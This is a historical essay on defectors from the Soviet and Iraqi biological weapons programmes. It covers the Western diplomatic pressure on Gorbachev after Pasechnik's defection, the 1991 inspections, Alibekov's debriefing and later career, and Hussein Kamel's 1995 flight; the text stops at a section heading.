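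Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected strongly. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated claims that it had never had biological weapons. The next day the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the passage and called its wording unfortunate. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, added that Karpov should not have circulated the draft.

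Those who favoured openness had therefore lost the argument within the Soviet government four months before any Western protest. Yazov's reasoning also applied to every later admission, because each would expose the earlier denials.

### The protest of May 1990

Davis said that by April, Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had authorised a démarche, or formal protest. Their ambassadors in Moscow, Jack Matlock and Sir Rodric Braithwaite, delivered it on 14 May. One of the officials who received them was Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. According to Bessmertnykh's notes, the ambassadors said they had information about a large secret biological weapons programme. Neither government announced the protest.

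The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, wrote to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about the programme, at Gorbachev's request. He acknowledged that by 1985 the defence ministry had 12 recipes for agents and the means to use them, but claimed that the Americans were doing similar work. Hoffman calls Zaikov's history of the programme very selective.

The letter is evidence against Gorbachev as well as Zaikov. Nobody has established what Gorbachev knew earlier, but from 15 May 1990 he knew there had been a programme. Urban, writing in 1993 without these papers, found it hard to believe that Gorbachev had not demanded an explanation.

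On 16 May 1990 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, approved instructions for talks with the American secretary of state, James Baker (CPSU Politburo, 1990). Zaikov, Yazov, Shevardnadze, the head of the KGB and others had proposed them. The instructions include a paragraph on biological weapons, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *Washington/Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020).

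Baker raised the subject the following day in Shevardnadze's limousine, on the way to see a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the army's biological institutes. With only two interpreters in the car, Baker handed over a short paper on what the Americans knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that he did not think it could be true, but would check. Zaikov had written to Shevardnadze about the programme two days before.

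According to Alibekov, Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote the reply to the démarche, and when he delivered it to the foreign ministry, Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

Bush and Gorbachev discussed the matter privately at Camp David on 2 June, and Thatcher flew to Moscow a few days later. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)* (2016) lists the papers that officials prepared for her. The Foreign Office wrote a brief on biological weapons, dated 1 June, with background and suggested lines. On 6 June her private secretary, Charles Powell, wrote a brief for the meeting that covered biological weapons among many other items, including Lithuania, Germany, Western aid and a royal visit.

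On 8 June Thatcher told Gorbachev that she had information about Soviet work on biological weapons and that it gravely concerned her. Hoffman quotes Gorbachev's answer: "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." Gorbachev had received Zaikov's letter more than three weeks earlier.

Powell (1990), in *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin*, recorded a good-humoured talk of two and a half hours, much of it about Germany. Gorbachev proposed that Germany should confirm its renunciation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The published version does not mention the Soviet programme, but its editors left out the last paragraphs. They were compiling documents on German unification and may have cut those paragraphs because they did not concern Germany.

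Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July, and Soviet officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft a reply. Shevardnadze's talking points for 1 August, translated under the title *Biological weapons*, include "We have no biological weapons." But he also offered visits to any biological facility named in the American paper, and invited American scientists to work there. This was a real concession, since the convention did not require it, but it also meant that Soviet officials would know well in advance which buildings to prepare. Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs and remarked that lying is always unproductive.

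### Four sites in January 1991

The two sides then negotiated for months. In mid-December 1990 the American members of a joint inspection team flew to London, expecting to continue to Moscow within a day or two. One of them, Frank Malinoski of the US Army's infectious disease institute, recalls in Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that a Soviet delegation stonewalled them there for two weeks, until the Americans went home for the holidays. After more diplomacy, 12 inspectors reached the Soviet Union in January. They had two weeks to inspect four Biopreparat sites: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Pasechnik had given them an idea of what they might find, so they took protective suits, vaccines and a trunk of medicines.

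Their hosts, among them Alibekov, made long speeches, forbade video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. Malinoski walked through rooms that had no equipment in them, including an empty two-storey cold store, and got only vague answers about what they had held. At Obolensk, Davis entered a dark steel test chamber, and his hosts told him the light was broken. When a colleague passed him a small torch, a Soviet official gripped it and would not let go for some minutes, apparently suspecting it was a secret sampling device. Davis saw dents in the chamber's inner door and took them for traces of explosive tests, but the hosts said workmen had used a hammer on the door because it had not fitted very well.

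At Koltsovo, the inspectors learned of work on smallpox. An international agreement allowed only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to keep the virus. Malinoski remembers the hosts saying they were working with the virus. Davis told Frontline that the hosts talked about smallpox DNA, denied having the virus, and then kept his group in a room for about an hour while they telephoned for instructions. The team had split up, so the two men may have heard different people.

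These visits support Pasechnik's account of what the inspectors could see for themselves, such as the size of the sites, the armed security and the test chambers. Malinoski thought the production equipment far too large for defence, since the American defensive programme managed with two buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The purpose of the work was harder to establish because the hosts called all of it defensive. When Frontline asked Malinoski for proof that this was untrue, he cited earlier intelligence and Pasechnik's information before mentioning the scale of the buildings. The inspectors partly judged what they saw by what Pasechnik had told them, so their verdict on Soviet intentions was not fully independent of him.

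Gorbachev still admitted nothing. On 15 March 1991 Baker told him that the Soviet Union had a colossal biological warfare programme. "Maybe all this is fantasy?" Gorbachev replied, according to Hoffman. John Major, who had succeeded Thatcher, also confronted him in Moscow that year, reportedly saying, "We've got the goods on you!"

Soviet negotiators meanwhile demanded to see American sites in return. Late in 1991 they toured Pine Bluff in Arkansas and other places where the United States had once made biological weapons, and found rusting equipment or buildings converted to other uses. The Americans answered their questions in great detail, and Davis hoped the Soviets would be equally frank. He thought some of the visitors believed what they saw, but harder-line colleagues prevailed afterwards in Moscow.

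### Yeltsin's admission

Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, contradicted the denials early in 1992. During a stop in London on his way to the United States, he told British leaders he had discovered that the biological weapons programme was still running. Davis had the impression that Yeltsin thought Gorbachev had deceived him. Yeltsin promised to do his best to end the programme, and said he wanted to dismiss its chiefs and move its scientists to civilian work.

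In April he issued a decree that acknowledged the offensive programme and banned further work. Urban reports that Russian officials later gave the United Nations a declaration naming Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo among the places involved, and that they claimed all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree.

The British and American governments did not believe this. On 24 August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, his American counterpart, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev. They feared that parts of the programme were continuing secretly and without Yeltsin's knowledge, and they mentioned work that would allow industrial production of a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics. Pasechnik had left before anyone achieved this, so they probably had a newer source. Another scientist from his institute had defected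 by then. A few weeks after the letter, the three governments agreed to allow inspections of suspected sites.

The foreign ministry had little power over Biopreparat. Gregory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister, told Urban that Biopreparat's people just said no when his ministry questioned them, and added, "So what can we do?" In December 1992 Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute. The new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, and kept to this after Urban pointed out that officials in Moscow had confirmed its role. Kalinin also kept his position.

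### Private pressure and its price

For about three years Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik and his information out of public view. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* (1993) explains that they feared weakening Gorbachev while they needed him for German unification and cuts in conventional forces. They were also trying to complete START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. A senior American official complained to the magazine that they were negotiating the treaty with a government whose highest leaders were lying to them. If he had said so publicly in 1990, the treaty's opponents could have argued against signing another agreement with that government.

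Gorbachev really was politically weak. Just before the Washington summit, Matlock described him as "less a man in control and more an embattled leader" in a cable that the National Security Archive published. Gorbachev was asking for loans, Lithuania had declared independence, and his colleagues had instructed him to reject a united Germany in NATO.

Private pressure also offered Soviet officials a way to back down without public humiliation. Davis summarised the message as a promise not to pillory them if they dealt with the problem. In return, the British and Americans got into four secret sites. They might not have got in if they had accused Moscow openly, given how Yazov had reacted to just a draft resolution. According to The Times, Alibekov said Pasechnik's revelations persuaded Gorbachev to end the programme. If Gorbachev gave such an order, the Hurd and Eagleburger letter suggests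 not everyone obeyed it.

But Soviet leaders could also deny everything in private and face very few consequences. Other members of the convention could not apply pressure too, because they did not know what Pasechnik had revealed. Malinoski told Frontline that the two governments wasted their best opportunity just after the inspections, when they should have insisted that the institutes close and that Moscow list their scientists. The Soviets demanded visits in return, which put the Americans on the defensive, and the administration was preoccupied with the war over Kuwait. Malinoski may overrate what insisting could have achieved, since Gorbachev's hold on the military was weak and even Yeltsin could not get his decree fully obeyed.

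Silence was reasonable in 1990, when Germany's future was unsettled and the case depended heavily on one man. Silence after January 1991 is harder to defend. By then Western experts had seen the sites, Germany had united, and Gorbachev was still calling the allegations fantasy. The START negotiations remained a reason to wait only until the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1991.

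### Pasechnik in Britain

The British government let Pasechnik speak publicly in early 1993. Urban's article of 23 January was the first in the British press to name him, and the BBC's *Newsnight* also interviewed him. Some accounts wrongly say he first spoke publicly in 1994, when the journalist James Adams described him in a book, *The New Spies*. Kucewicz (1993) had already cited the reports in *The Spectator* and *Newsweek* and on the BBC in a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson dated 15 March 1993.

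Pasechnik worked for ten years at the Department of Health's centre for applied microbiology in Wiltshire. He then founded a company, Regma Biotechnologies, to develop alternatives to conventional antibiotics, beginning with a treatment for tuberculosis. In the last weeks of his life he offered the government his research on anthrax because of the threat of bioterrorism. He died of a stroke on 21 November 2001, aged 64.

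Parts of the British record are still closed. When officials released the file on Thatcher's Moscow visit in December 2016, they withheld eight documents. They did not release a briefing note by Powell, published as *Foreign policy*, until July 2019, although it is only two pages long and the Soviet biological programme is just one of its topics. The debriefing reports appear to remain secret. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what Pasechnik volunteered in his first days in England and what he said only after months of questions.

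## Kanatjan Alibekov, 1992: a deputy chief describes the whole programme

As first deputy chief of Biopreparat, Kanatjan Alibekov had helped to run all of its institutes and had been responsible for some 40 facilities. When he reached the United States in October 1992, he could describe how the institutes, the production plants and the army worked together, whereas Vladimir Pasechnik had known only one institute thoroughly.

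### What a deputy chief could see

Alibekov had spent most of his career on production, the largest gap in Pasechnik's knowledge. He trained as an army doctor, worked at two Biopreparat plants, and in 1983, at 32, took command of a third, at Stepnogorsk, with orders to develop a new anthrax weapon. Alibek and Handelman write that when Pasechnik defected, Alibekov thought Pasechnik knew the research well but knew very little about how the plants made weapons in quantity.

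In Moscow Alibekov also saw Biopreparat's plans and budget. Its last five-year plan listed nearly 300 projects. In 1990 a general at the state planning agency told him that 300 million roubles were available for Biopreparat that year, and complained that Alibekov had not supplied enough programmes to spend them on. Pasechnik had put the annual budget at 100 million. The two figures may cover different things, but Alibekov, unlike Pasechnik, dealt with the planners.

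Alibekov also knew something about how the army meant to use the weapons. Late in the winter of 1988, by his account, the head of the Fifteenth Directorate introduced him to three colonels who wanted to put germs on SS-18 missiles, which could reach the United States. They asked how long his plants would need to prepare, and he said about two weeks. Pasechnik had never come that close to a war plan. But the colonels did not tell Alibekov the targets, and his accounts of them differ. In the book, New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up at later meetings, while in his interview with Frontline he said only that "we can assume" cities such as New York.

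Alibek told Congress that Soviet doctrine reserved biological weapons for use against distant countries and areas well behind the front, and ruled out using them on the battlefield. This agrees with Pasechnik's account.

Even as a deputy chief, Alibek did not know about all of the programme's facilities. In the book's appendix listing them, he and Handelman warn that he knew only indirectly about two or three that belonged to the ministries of defence and agriculture. Nobody had ever told him about the KGB's facilities.

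### From host to defector

Alibekov first proposed cutting the programme in order to save part of it. After Pasechnik defected, the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, recommended closing the production lines before foreigners could see them. Alibekov agreed, because Biopreparat would keep its research and strains and could return to full capacity in three or four months. In the spring of 1990 he and a colleague drafted a short decree for Gorbachev to sign, ending Biopreparat's offensive work. The signed version came back on 5 May with an extra paragraph requiring Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready for production. Alibekov's superior, Yury Kalinin, was delighted and said that everyone could now do what they wanted. Alibekov used the decree to order the destruction of a test chamber at Stepnogorsk, while another manager used it to authorise railway wagons that could carry mobile production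 plants.

Alibek and Handelman describe officials debating in March 1990 how to answer British and American accusations, but the two countries' ambassadors did not deliver their protest until 14 May. Alibekov may have been thinking of earlier American questions about the Sverdlovsk outbreak, or he may have confused the order of events. He is also the main witness for the decree Gorbachev signed on 5 May. If Gorbachev read the decree, he knew about the programme ten days before Zaikov wrote to him about it.

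When Moscow agreed to let in Western inspectors, Kalinin told Alibekov to work out which sites Biopreparat could sacrifice. The four they opened included Pasechnik's institute, where staff had already removed the evidence of weapons work. Alibekov had two of the other sites disinfected. The hosts then warned the visitors that entering some laboratories might mean weeks in quarantine, although the rooms were already harmless. Kalinin also made Alibekov act as host, and he found he enjoyed it. He deceived the American inspectors with some skill, less than two years before he asked their government to believe him.

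He still thought the Americans were doing the same. In 1990 he had asked two generals, one from the KGB and one from military intelligence, for everything they had on the American programme, and they could name only old sites that he knew to be inactive. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, the delegation demanded to enter a round building that their briefers had identified as a test chamber. It held road salt, which a colonel tasted to make sure. At Pine Bluff another colonel stopped the bus and climbed a water tower. Alibekov paid more attention to the dust, and on the floor of a disused building he picked up a notebook with entries from 1973. He became convinced that the American programme was over.

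According to Alibekov, the head of the Fifteenth Directorate had threatened to dismiss his own men on the delegation if they found no evidence of an American programme. Kalinin and a colleague then attached a summary to the delegation's report, claiming the visit had proved that one existed. Alibekov says he resigned from Biopreparat because of this.

On the same trip he made a contact who gave him a way out. Lisa Bronson, a Pentagon official, had travelled with the delegation, and near the White House he asked her whether someone with his experience could find a job in America. She said he could if he learned English. The next summer he gave Bronson's card to a businesswoman who lived in New York, and she called the number. In September 1992, before his debriefing began, the woman passed on an American offer to arrange paid work for him as a consultant on biological defence.

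### A year of questions

Nearly every weekday morning for about a year, Alibekov drove to an office building in northern Virginia to answer questions. His questioners were intelligence officers and officials from the departments of State, Defense and Agriculture and the arms control agency, and there were so many that he lost track of who was who. The sessions reminded him of academic seminars rather than the spy story he had expected.

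The questioners mostly wanted to know which stocks, plants and laboratories the Russians had closed. When Alibekov talked about what the weapons might do, one defence analyst told him that they were interested only in what he knew, "not what you think could happen". This was sensible because it separated what he had seen from what he feared, but it frustrated Alibekov. He had a point, because officials who have never made such a weapon will not know which details to ask for or whether a production figure is plausible.

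William Patrick joined the debriefing after about two months. He had been in charge of developing biological weapons at Fort Detrick until President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and had then worked on defence against them. In NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* (2001), an exchange between the two men for American public television, Patrick recalled circling Washington's ring road several times on the way to a safe house, in case anyone was following him. He handed Alibekov a business card with a skull and crossbones on it, and Alibekov, who spoke no English, burst out laughing.

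Each man was testing the other. Alibekov was not yet certain that the Americans had given up their weapons, and wanted to find out whether Patrick had worked in the field. A short conversation persuaded him, and he gave Patrick the production figures. He said he had been disappointed that Stepnogorsk could make no more than 300 tons of anthrax in 250 days, because he had hoped for 1,000. Patrick put his head down on the table and said "Oh, my God". Patrick later estimated that this one plant could have out-produced the American programme by 300 to 1.

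Patrick concluded that Alibekov was telling the truth about his work and that the United States had badly underestimated the Soviet programme. His judgement deserves weight because he had solved the same practical problems and would have been hard to bluff. But he told NOVA that the Americans had known absolutely nothing about the Soviet programme, so he could judge whether the methods and quantities made sense but had no records of his own to check them against.

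Alibekov and Patrick later wrote a secret history of both programmes, and they noticed how closely the Soviet one had followed the American. Soviet scientists had sometimes tested the same germs, in the same kinds of aerosol, within a year of the Americans. Alibekov suspects a spy at Fort Detrick. He cites the memoirs of Pavel Sudoplatov, a Soviet intelligence general, who wrote that secret American papers on germ weapons had regularly reached Moscow in the 1940s and 1950s. Patrick agreed that the evidence was compelling, though no one he had worked with had ever suspected a spy. Some of the similarities could have arisen because the two teams had the same goal, or because Soviet scientists read American journals. Neither would explain how the Soviets knew when the Americans planned to hold field tests in the Pacific, as Patrick says they did.

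### What other evidence supports

Alibekov's account is reliable in outline, because it matches Pasechnik's debriefing, what the inspectors saw in 1991, Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev and what Yeltsin's government admitted.

Physical evidence also supports his claims about production capacity. Stepnogorsk, the plant he had commanded, was in Kazakhstan, outside Russian control, and in 1998 the Kazakh government agreed to dismantle it in return for millions of dollars from the United States. Outsiders could therefore examine it. Its large fermenters are evidence of how much it could have made in a war, which is how Alibekov himself describes the 300 tons. For several other plants, he gives the quantities planners had assigned. Those figures deserve more caution, because plants did not necessarily meet Soviet targets.

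His figures for finished stocks are less well supported. He told Frontline that the army had kept about 20 tons each of plague and smallpox, and that it had made hundreds of tons of anthrax. His statements about when the stocks were destroyed do not quite agree. He told Frontline that they were gone by about the end of the 1980s, but in 1999 he told Congress that their destruction was part of the cuts that followed Yeltsin's decree of 1992. The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul* reports that some experts also found one of his smallpox quantities improbably high, because much less would have been enough. That is a poor argument, because by the same reasoning most of the nuclear warheads that both superpowers built would be improbable too.

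### Combined viruses and continuing Russian work

Early in 1994 Alibekov, then living in America as Ken Alibek, read an article by Sergei Netyosov, the deputy scientific director of Vector. The article described putting foreign genes into vaccinia, a harmless relative of the smallpox virus. Alibek thought he recognised the project. He says that in 1989 he granted Netyosov 100,000 roubles for research towards a smallpox weapon that would carry a second disease. In 1997 the same team reported adding an Ebola gene to vaccinia and presented the work as a step towards a vaccine. Alibek believed that Vector was still following the old plan and using vaccinia as a stand-in for smallpox.

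Peter Jahrling, a scientist at the American army's infectious disease institute, attended some of the early debriefings and called the idea of a combined weapon "sheer fantasy". Other scientists asked why anyone would want one, since smallpox and Ebola are each deadly enough. Alibek answered that nobody had refused to build the hydrogen bomb on the grounds that the atomic bomb was enough. This is a reasonable answer about motive, but it does not address the objection that a combined virus might not work. Alibek himself had doubted in 1990 that it would, because Western experiments suggested that adding the genes weakened the virus.

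Alibek is a good witness to the project's existence, since he says he funded it. Sergei Popov, who had worked at both Vector and Obolensky and also left for the West in 1992, has described putting genes into viruses for the weapons programme, though he and Alibek later became colleagues, so their accounts may not be fully independent. Vector's purpose in the 1990s can only be inferred, because vaccine researchers do similar experiments. Alibek told Frontline that he called such research a "dark zone", meaning that its results could serve either defence or attack. He also writes that he cannot know whether anyone ever made a virus that combined smallpox and Ebola.

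He was equally sure that Russia had kept part of its old programme, but here too he was inferring from outside, because his access had ended in February 1992. He told Congress that Russia had never opened many of the sites to foreigners, still denied much of the programme's history, and published research that looked to him like weapons work. He had noticed that the commanders of the three main military institutes had all become generals. He also quoted one general, who ran the army's compound at Sverdlovsk, as saying in 1997, "We are restoring what was destroyed between 1986 and 1989". The general might have meant a weapons plant or only some buildings.

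American officials replied that they could not deduce intentions from research, and that Moscow was unlikely to spend scarce money on germ weapons or risk its new partnership with Washington. Alibek conceded that he thought Russia had destroyed its stocks, and he named several plants that it had converted to civilian work. His estimate that Russia could resume production in two to three months was about its capacity, not about whether it was making weapons.

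In August 1992, two months before Alibek arrived, Hurd and Eagleburger had already written to the Russian foreign minister about suspected hidden work. In 2021 the US State Department judged in its annual report on arms control compliance that Russia maintained an offensive biological weapons programme. The public version gave very little evidence, so it supports Alibek's general conclusion but does not confirm what he said about particular institutes in the 1990s.

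### What he had heard about other countries

At Biopreparat, Alibekov received secret reports twice a month on germ weapons abroad. They mentioned a programme in Iraq, a large research complex near Pyongyang in North Korea, and a suspicious plant in north-eastern China. Most of the reports came from the KGB and military intelligence, which had also assured him that the United States had a programme. After his visit to Pine Bluff, he had good reason to question their other claims.

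After he left, Alibek depended on acquaintances for news of Soviet scientists. He and Handelman write that he had "heard" of several former colleagues going to Iraq and North Korea, and that the director of a Biopreparat institute had told him of five in Iran. In 1999 he told Congress of "unconfirmed information" that scientists from the army's institute at Kirov had visited North Korea in the early 1990s. Alibek was open about the uncertainty, but newspapers and politicians easily drop a word like "unconfirmed" when they repeat a claim. Other sources give a fuller picture of where Soviet scientists went.

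The most serious of these claims is about smallpox. Alibek and Handelman include it among the agents "believed to be" in Saddam Hussein's arsenal, without saying who believed this. Yet Alibek told Congress in the same year that, as far as he knew, neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had exported weapons strains. Iraq could have obtained the virus elsewhere, but neither the book nor the testimony contains evidence that it did. Alibek also said there was no doubt Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. American-led teams searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found no biological weapons.

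He had even less evidence for his suspicions of India. On an official visit to New Delhi in 1989 he saw armed soldiers and coded locks at a biotechnology agency, and a guard followed him into the lavatory. He and his colleagues took this as a sign of weapons work. But a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses may need locks and guards for ordinary reasons, and the guard may have followed him because he was a Soviet colonel. He suspected Cuba partly because Kalinin had returned from a visit there convinced that it had a weapons programme. The American government also suspected Cuba, but later removed it, along with Iraq and Libya, from its list of countries with offensive programmes.

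One of Alibekov's stories had some outside support. A senior officer had boasted to him that Soviet aircraft spread glanders, a disease of horses that also infects people, over guerrillas in Afghanistan between 1982 and 1984. When Alibekov repeated this in a debriefing, an American intelligence official looked startled and said there had been unexplained reports of disease among the guerrillas. Outbreaks are common in wars, so those reports prove little. The story is still more credible than his others about foreign countries, because the officer belonged to the organisation that would have supplied the germs.

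### From secret briefings to public warnings

For several years the American government kept Alibek out of public view. Press reports in 1993 and 1994 mentioned a second defector from the biological weapons programme without naming him. Officials warned him against speaking too bluntly about Russia. One conceded that questionable work might be going on there, but said diplomacy required silence.

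He became a public figure in 1998. In March The New Yorker published a long profile of him, *The Bioweaponeers* (Preston, 1998), which described a quiet man of 47 who rented a flat in Virginia, five minutes' walk from his job at a private consulting firm. In May he testified before the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. He introduced himself as a man who had developed biological weapons for nearly twenty years, and he now spoke about terrorism as well as Russia (*Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, 1998).

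In *Biohazard*, published in 1999, Alibek wrote that he wanted to correct Western scientists who thought such weapons could not work. He named sites, officials and projects, and said he had resolved to keep secret only the details of his escape, because revealing them would endanger the people in several countries who had helped him. The secret history he had written with Patrick presumably also stayed secret.

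The book's account of Biopreparat is more dependable than its warnings about terrorists. In the prologue Alibek calls biological weapons "cheap, easy to make, and easy to use". He was more careful with Frontline, saying that sophisticated weapons were quite difficult to make and beyond ordinary terrorists, while crude ones were not very difficult. His own best example, Aum Shinrikyo, weakens the prologue's claim. The wealthy Japanese sect had a trained biologist and tried nine times between 1990 and 1995 to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin in Japanese cities, but failed every time. Patrick doubted that terrorists without long training could do serious harm on their own, and worried more about a government helping them.

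Alibek's warnings fit prevailing opinion in Washington. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, argues that by the end of the Clinton administration the idea that bioterrorism posed a huge threat had become received wisdom, despite informed dissent. Alibek was a persuasive witness for that idea because he had made biological weapons, but his experience came from a state programme with tens of thousands of staff, and he had no special knowledge of terrorists.

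### An income from biodefence

Alibek worked for a series of American research organisations and contractors. By October 1999 he was chief scientist at one called Hadron. In 2002 a business magazine gave him an award for one of the largest federal research contracts given to a small company. He later ran AFG Biosolutions, a Maryland firm that worked on immunity to infection, and became a professor at George Mason University in Virginia. He helped found the university's graduate programme in biodefence and secure $40 million in public grants for a high-security laboratory.

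He also recommended to Congress the kind of research he was trying to do. He argued that the country could not vaccinate everyone against dozens of possible germs, and should look for drugs that strengthen the body's general defences against infection. He told Frontline that, with enough support, this research could make biological weapons "absolutely useless" within three to five years, but no one has achieved this.

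In July 2007 David Willman of the Los Angeles Times published "Selling the threat of bioterrorism", an investigation of how Alibek had profited from the fear his warnings encouraged. It also questioned some of his science. In 2003, for example, he and another professor had announced that smallpox vaccination might make people more resistant to HIV. Two leading medical journals rejected the work after expert review. Donald Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign against smallpox, said, "I would put no credence in it at all." Alibek had also lent his name to a dietary supplement, sold online, that was supposed to strengthen the immune system.

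His defenders can reasonably reply that Patrick, who was better able to judge than almost anyone, vouched for what Alibek said about the Soviet programme. The search for broad treatments was more than a private sales pitch, since a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of an organisation that advises the American government on science, made it a high priority in December 1998. Henderson was among the scientists who endorsed the recommendation. Alibek and his colleagues also published laboratory results on the vaccine and HIV in a peer-reviewed journal in 2010, though an effect in laboratory cells does not show that the vaccine would protect people.

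They can also point out that a former weapons scientist has little else to sell. Alibek says he avoided approaches from people connected with the governments of South Korea, France and Israel, partly because he feared his advice might help someone make weapons. Only his own account supports this, but if it is true, it suggests that money was not his only concern.

His income is a reason to examine his claims more closely, but it affects some much more than others. He gave his account of Biopreparat in private in 1992 and 1993, years before he had a company or a public reputation to promote. His hosts had promised him work, so he had some reason to impress them, but other evidence has confirmed the main points. He also made the threat look smaller in some respects, saying that Russia no longer had stocks and that he doubted its government would sell strains abroad.

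His incentive matters most where he predicted the future or recommended a remedy. Soviet archives cannot show how likely a terrorist attack is, and he stood to gain if Congress accepted both his estimate and his solution. On those subjects, listeners should have treated him like any other contractor. They should also have been sceptical of the officials who dismissed his suspicions of Russia, because at least one had admitted putting diplomacy first.

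The HIV episode damages his reputation as a medical researcher and may show that he was too optimistic about a new drug, but it has little bearing on how accurately he remembers what he saw at Stepnogorsk.

Alibek had begun to move away from biodefence before Willman's article appeared. In 2006 he founded a pharmaceutical company that built a factory near Kyiv, and he stepped down as its president in the summer of 2008, soon after the factory opened. From 2010 he worked in Kazakhstan, whose defence ministry had once offered to make him a general. He taught at Nazarbayev University in the capital and ran a national cancer and transplant centre. In 2018 the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz reported that his cancer project had received more than a billion tenge of public money without significant results, and that the patent office had rejected three of his applications because they contained nothing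 new.

An Ohio company, Locus Fermentation Solutions, hired him in 2015 to direct research. Now in his mid-seventies, he works on autism, which one of his daughters has. He believes that infections before birth cause it, and more than 1,000 children have received his treatment. Some of his early papers describe groups of 6 and 11 children, with no untreated children for comparison, so nobody can tell from them whether the treatment helped.

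## Hussein Kamel, 1995: a departure that made Iraq hand over its papers

United Nations inspectors first questioned Hussein Kamel on the evening of 22 August 1995, two weeks after he left Iraq. The interview lasted about three hours, whereas Kanatjan Alibekov's debriefing took about a year. In the two weeks before the interview, Iraq had withdrawn a false declaration about germ weapons, admitted loading germs into missile warheads and led the inspectors to more than half a million pages of hidden documents.

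Kamel's departure released far more information than his statements did, because it led Iraqi officials to hand over documents that were still in Iraq when he left. The usual account credits what he said. The introduction to Frontline's *a defector's revelations* attributes a series of shocking disclosures to him, and Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) wrongly states that he smuggled out "tons of documents".

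### What Iraq had admitted before he left

The 1991 ceasefire terms barred Iraq from exporting oil until the Security Council decided that the country had disarmed. In *Iraq Disarmed* (2023), Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, treats this link as central to the disputes that followed the ceasefire. Iraq needed him to report that the weapons were gone.

In June 1995 he came close to doing so, telling the Council that Iraq had met most of its obligations on missiles and chemical weapons. Biology was the main exception, because Iraq still maintained that ten people had done a little defensive research between 1985 and 1990.

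The inspectors had good reason to doubt Iraq's claim that a plant called Al Hakam made chicken feed. In *Rolf Ekeus*, an oral history interview by Krasno (1998), Ekéus said the plant stood in a remote place behind a double fence with watchtowers and had cages that looked big enough for monkeys. The Iraqis handed over drawings of a building there but left out the part that would have shown the ventilation, which must be very elaborate in a laboratory that grows dangerous microbes. Iraq had also imported expensive air filters, and officials told Ekéus that farmers needed them because of the smell of their cows.

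In April 1995 UNSCOM warned the Council of a high risk that Iraq had used some of its biological imports for banned work. Ekéus later credited this finding to his scientists, including the British weapons expert David Kelly, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

On 1 July 1995 Iraqi officials told Ekéus that Iraq had run an offensive biological programme and produced agents in quantity, but denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the commission's own investigations. The admission was also part of a bargain over sanctions. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, had said in May that Iraq would discuss the biological programme if it saw a prospect of sanctions ending, and Ekéus's June report encouraged him enough to go ahead. Kamel was still a minister in Baghdad on 1 July, so his defection cannot explain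 the admission.

The bargain soon broke down. On 17 July Saddam Hussein threatened to end cooperation unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister then set a deadline of 31 August. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekéus what it called a full, final and complete disclosure of the biological programme, again denying it had made weapons. The next day Aziz told Ekéus to take the ultimatum to the Council. Ekéus described these events in a report that October, issued as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

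### Thirteen days in August

Kamel left Baghdad at about eight in the evening on 7 August with his brother, their wives, who were both Saddam's daughters, and their children. They travelled in an official motorcade, supposedly on their way to a conference in Bulgaria. Kamel told Fischer, who interviewed him for Time magazine the next month, that nobody at the border asked for his passport. They reached Amman, the Jordanian capital, at half past three in the morning and needed a taxi to guide them to a hotel.

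Kamel told Fischer he had left because criticism was futile and the regime executed too many people. King Hussein of Jordan called the defection a family crisis, and Kamel had long feuded with Saddam's elder son, Uday. He may also have expected to lose his position. The Wilson Center's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service on the Defection* (1995) contains the papers of an Iraqi intelligence committee that met on 28 August to discuss why he had fled. The committee noted that Saddam had put the country's industrial organisations under financial audit and that the security service had begun to investigate Kamel and his relatives.

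Within a week, on 13 August, General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, invited Ekéus back to Baghdad. He wrote that the government had found out that Kamel had hidden information from the inspectors and had forbidden technicians to tell Aziz or Rashid about it. Aziz cancelled the deadline the next day. On 17 August, in Baghdad, Iraqi officials told Ekéus to disregard the declaration they had given him on 4 August. They said that just before the Gulf War, Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Over the next two days they admitted that Iraq had also built its own engines for long-range missiles.

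The Iraqis had still given Ekéus almost nothing on paper. On 20 August, as he prepared to leave the country, he complained about this publicly. Rashid then suggested that he stop at a farm that had belonged to Kamel on the way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found metal and wooden boxes full of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs, along with some banned missile parts. Ekéus went home by way of Jordan, where he met Kamel two days later.

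### Why Baghdad disclosed first

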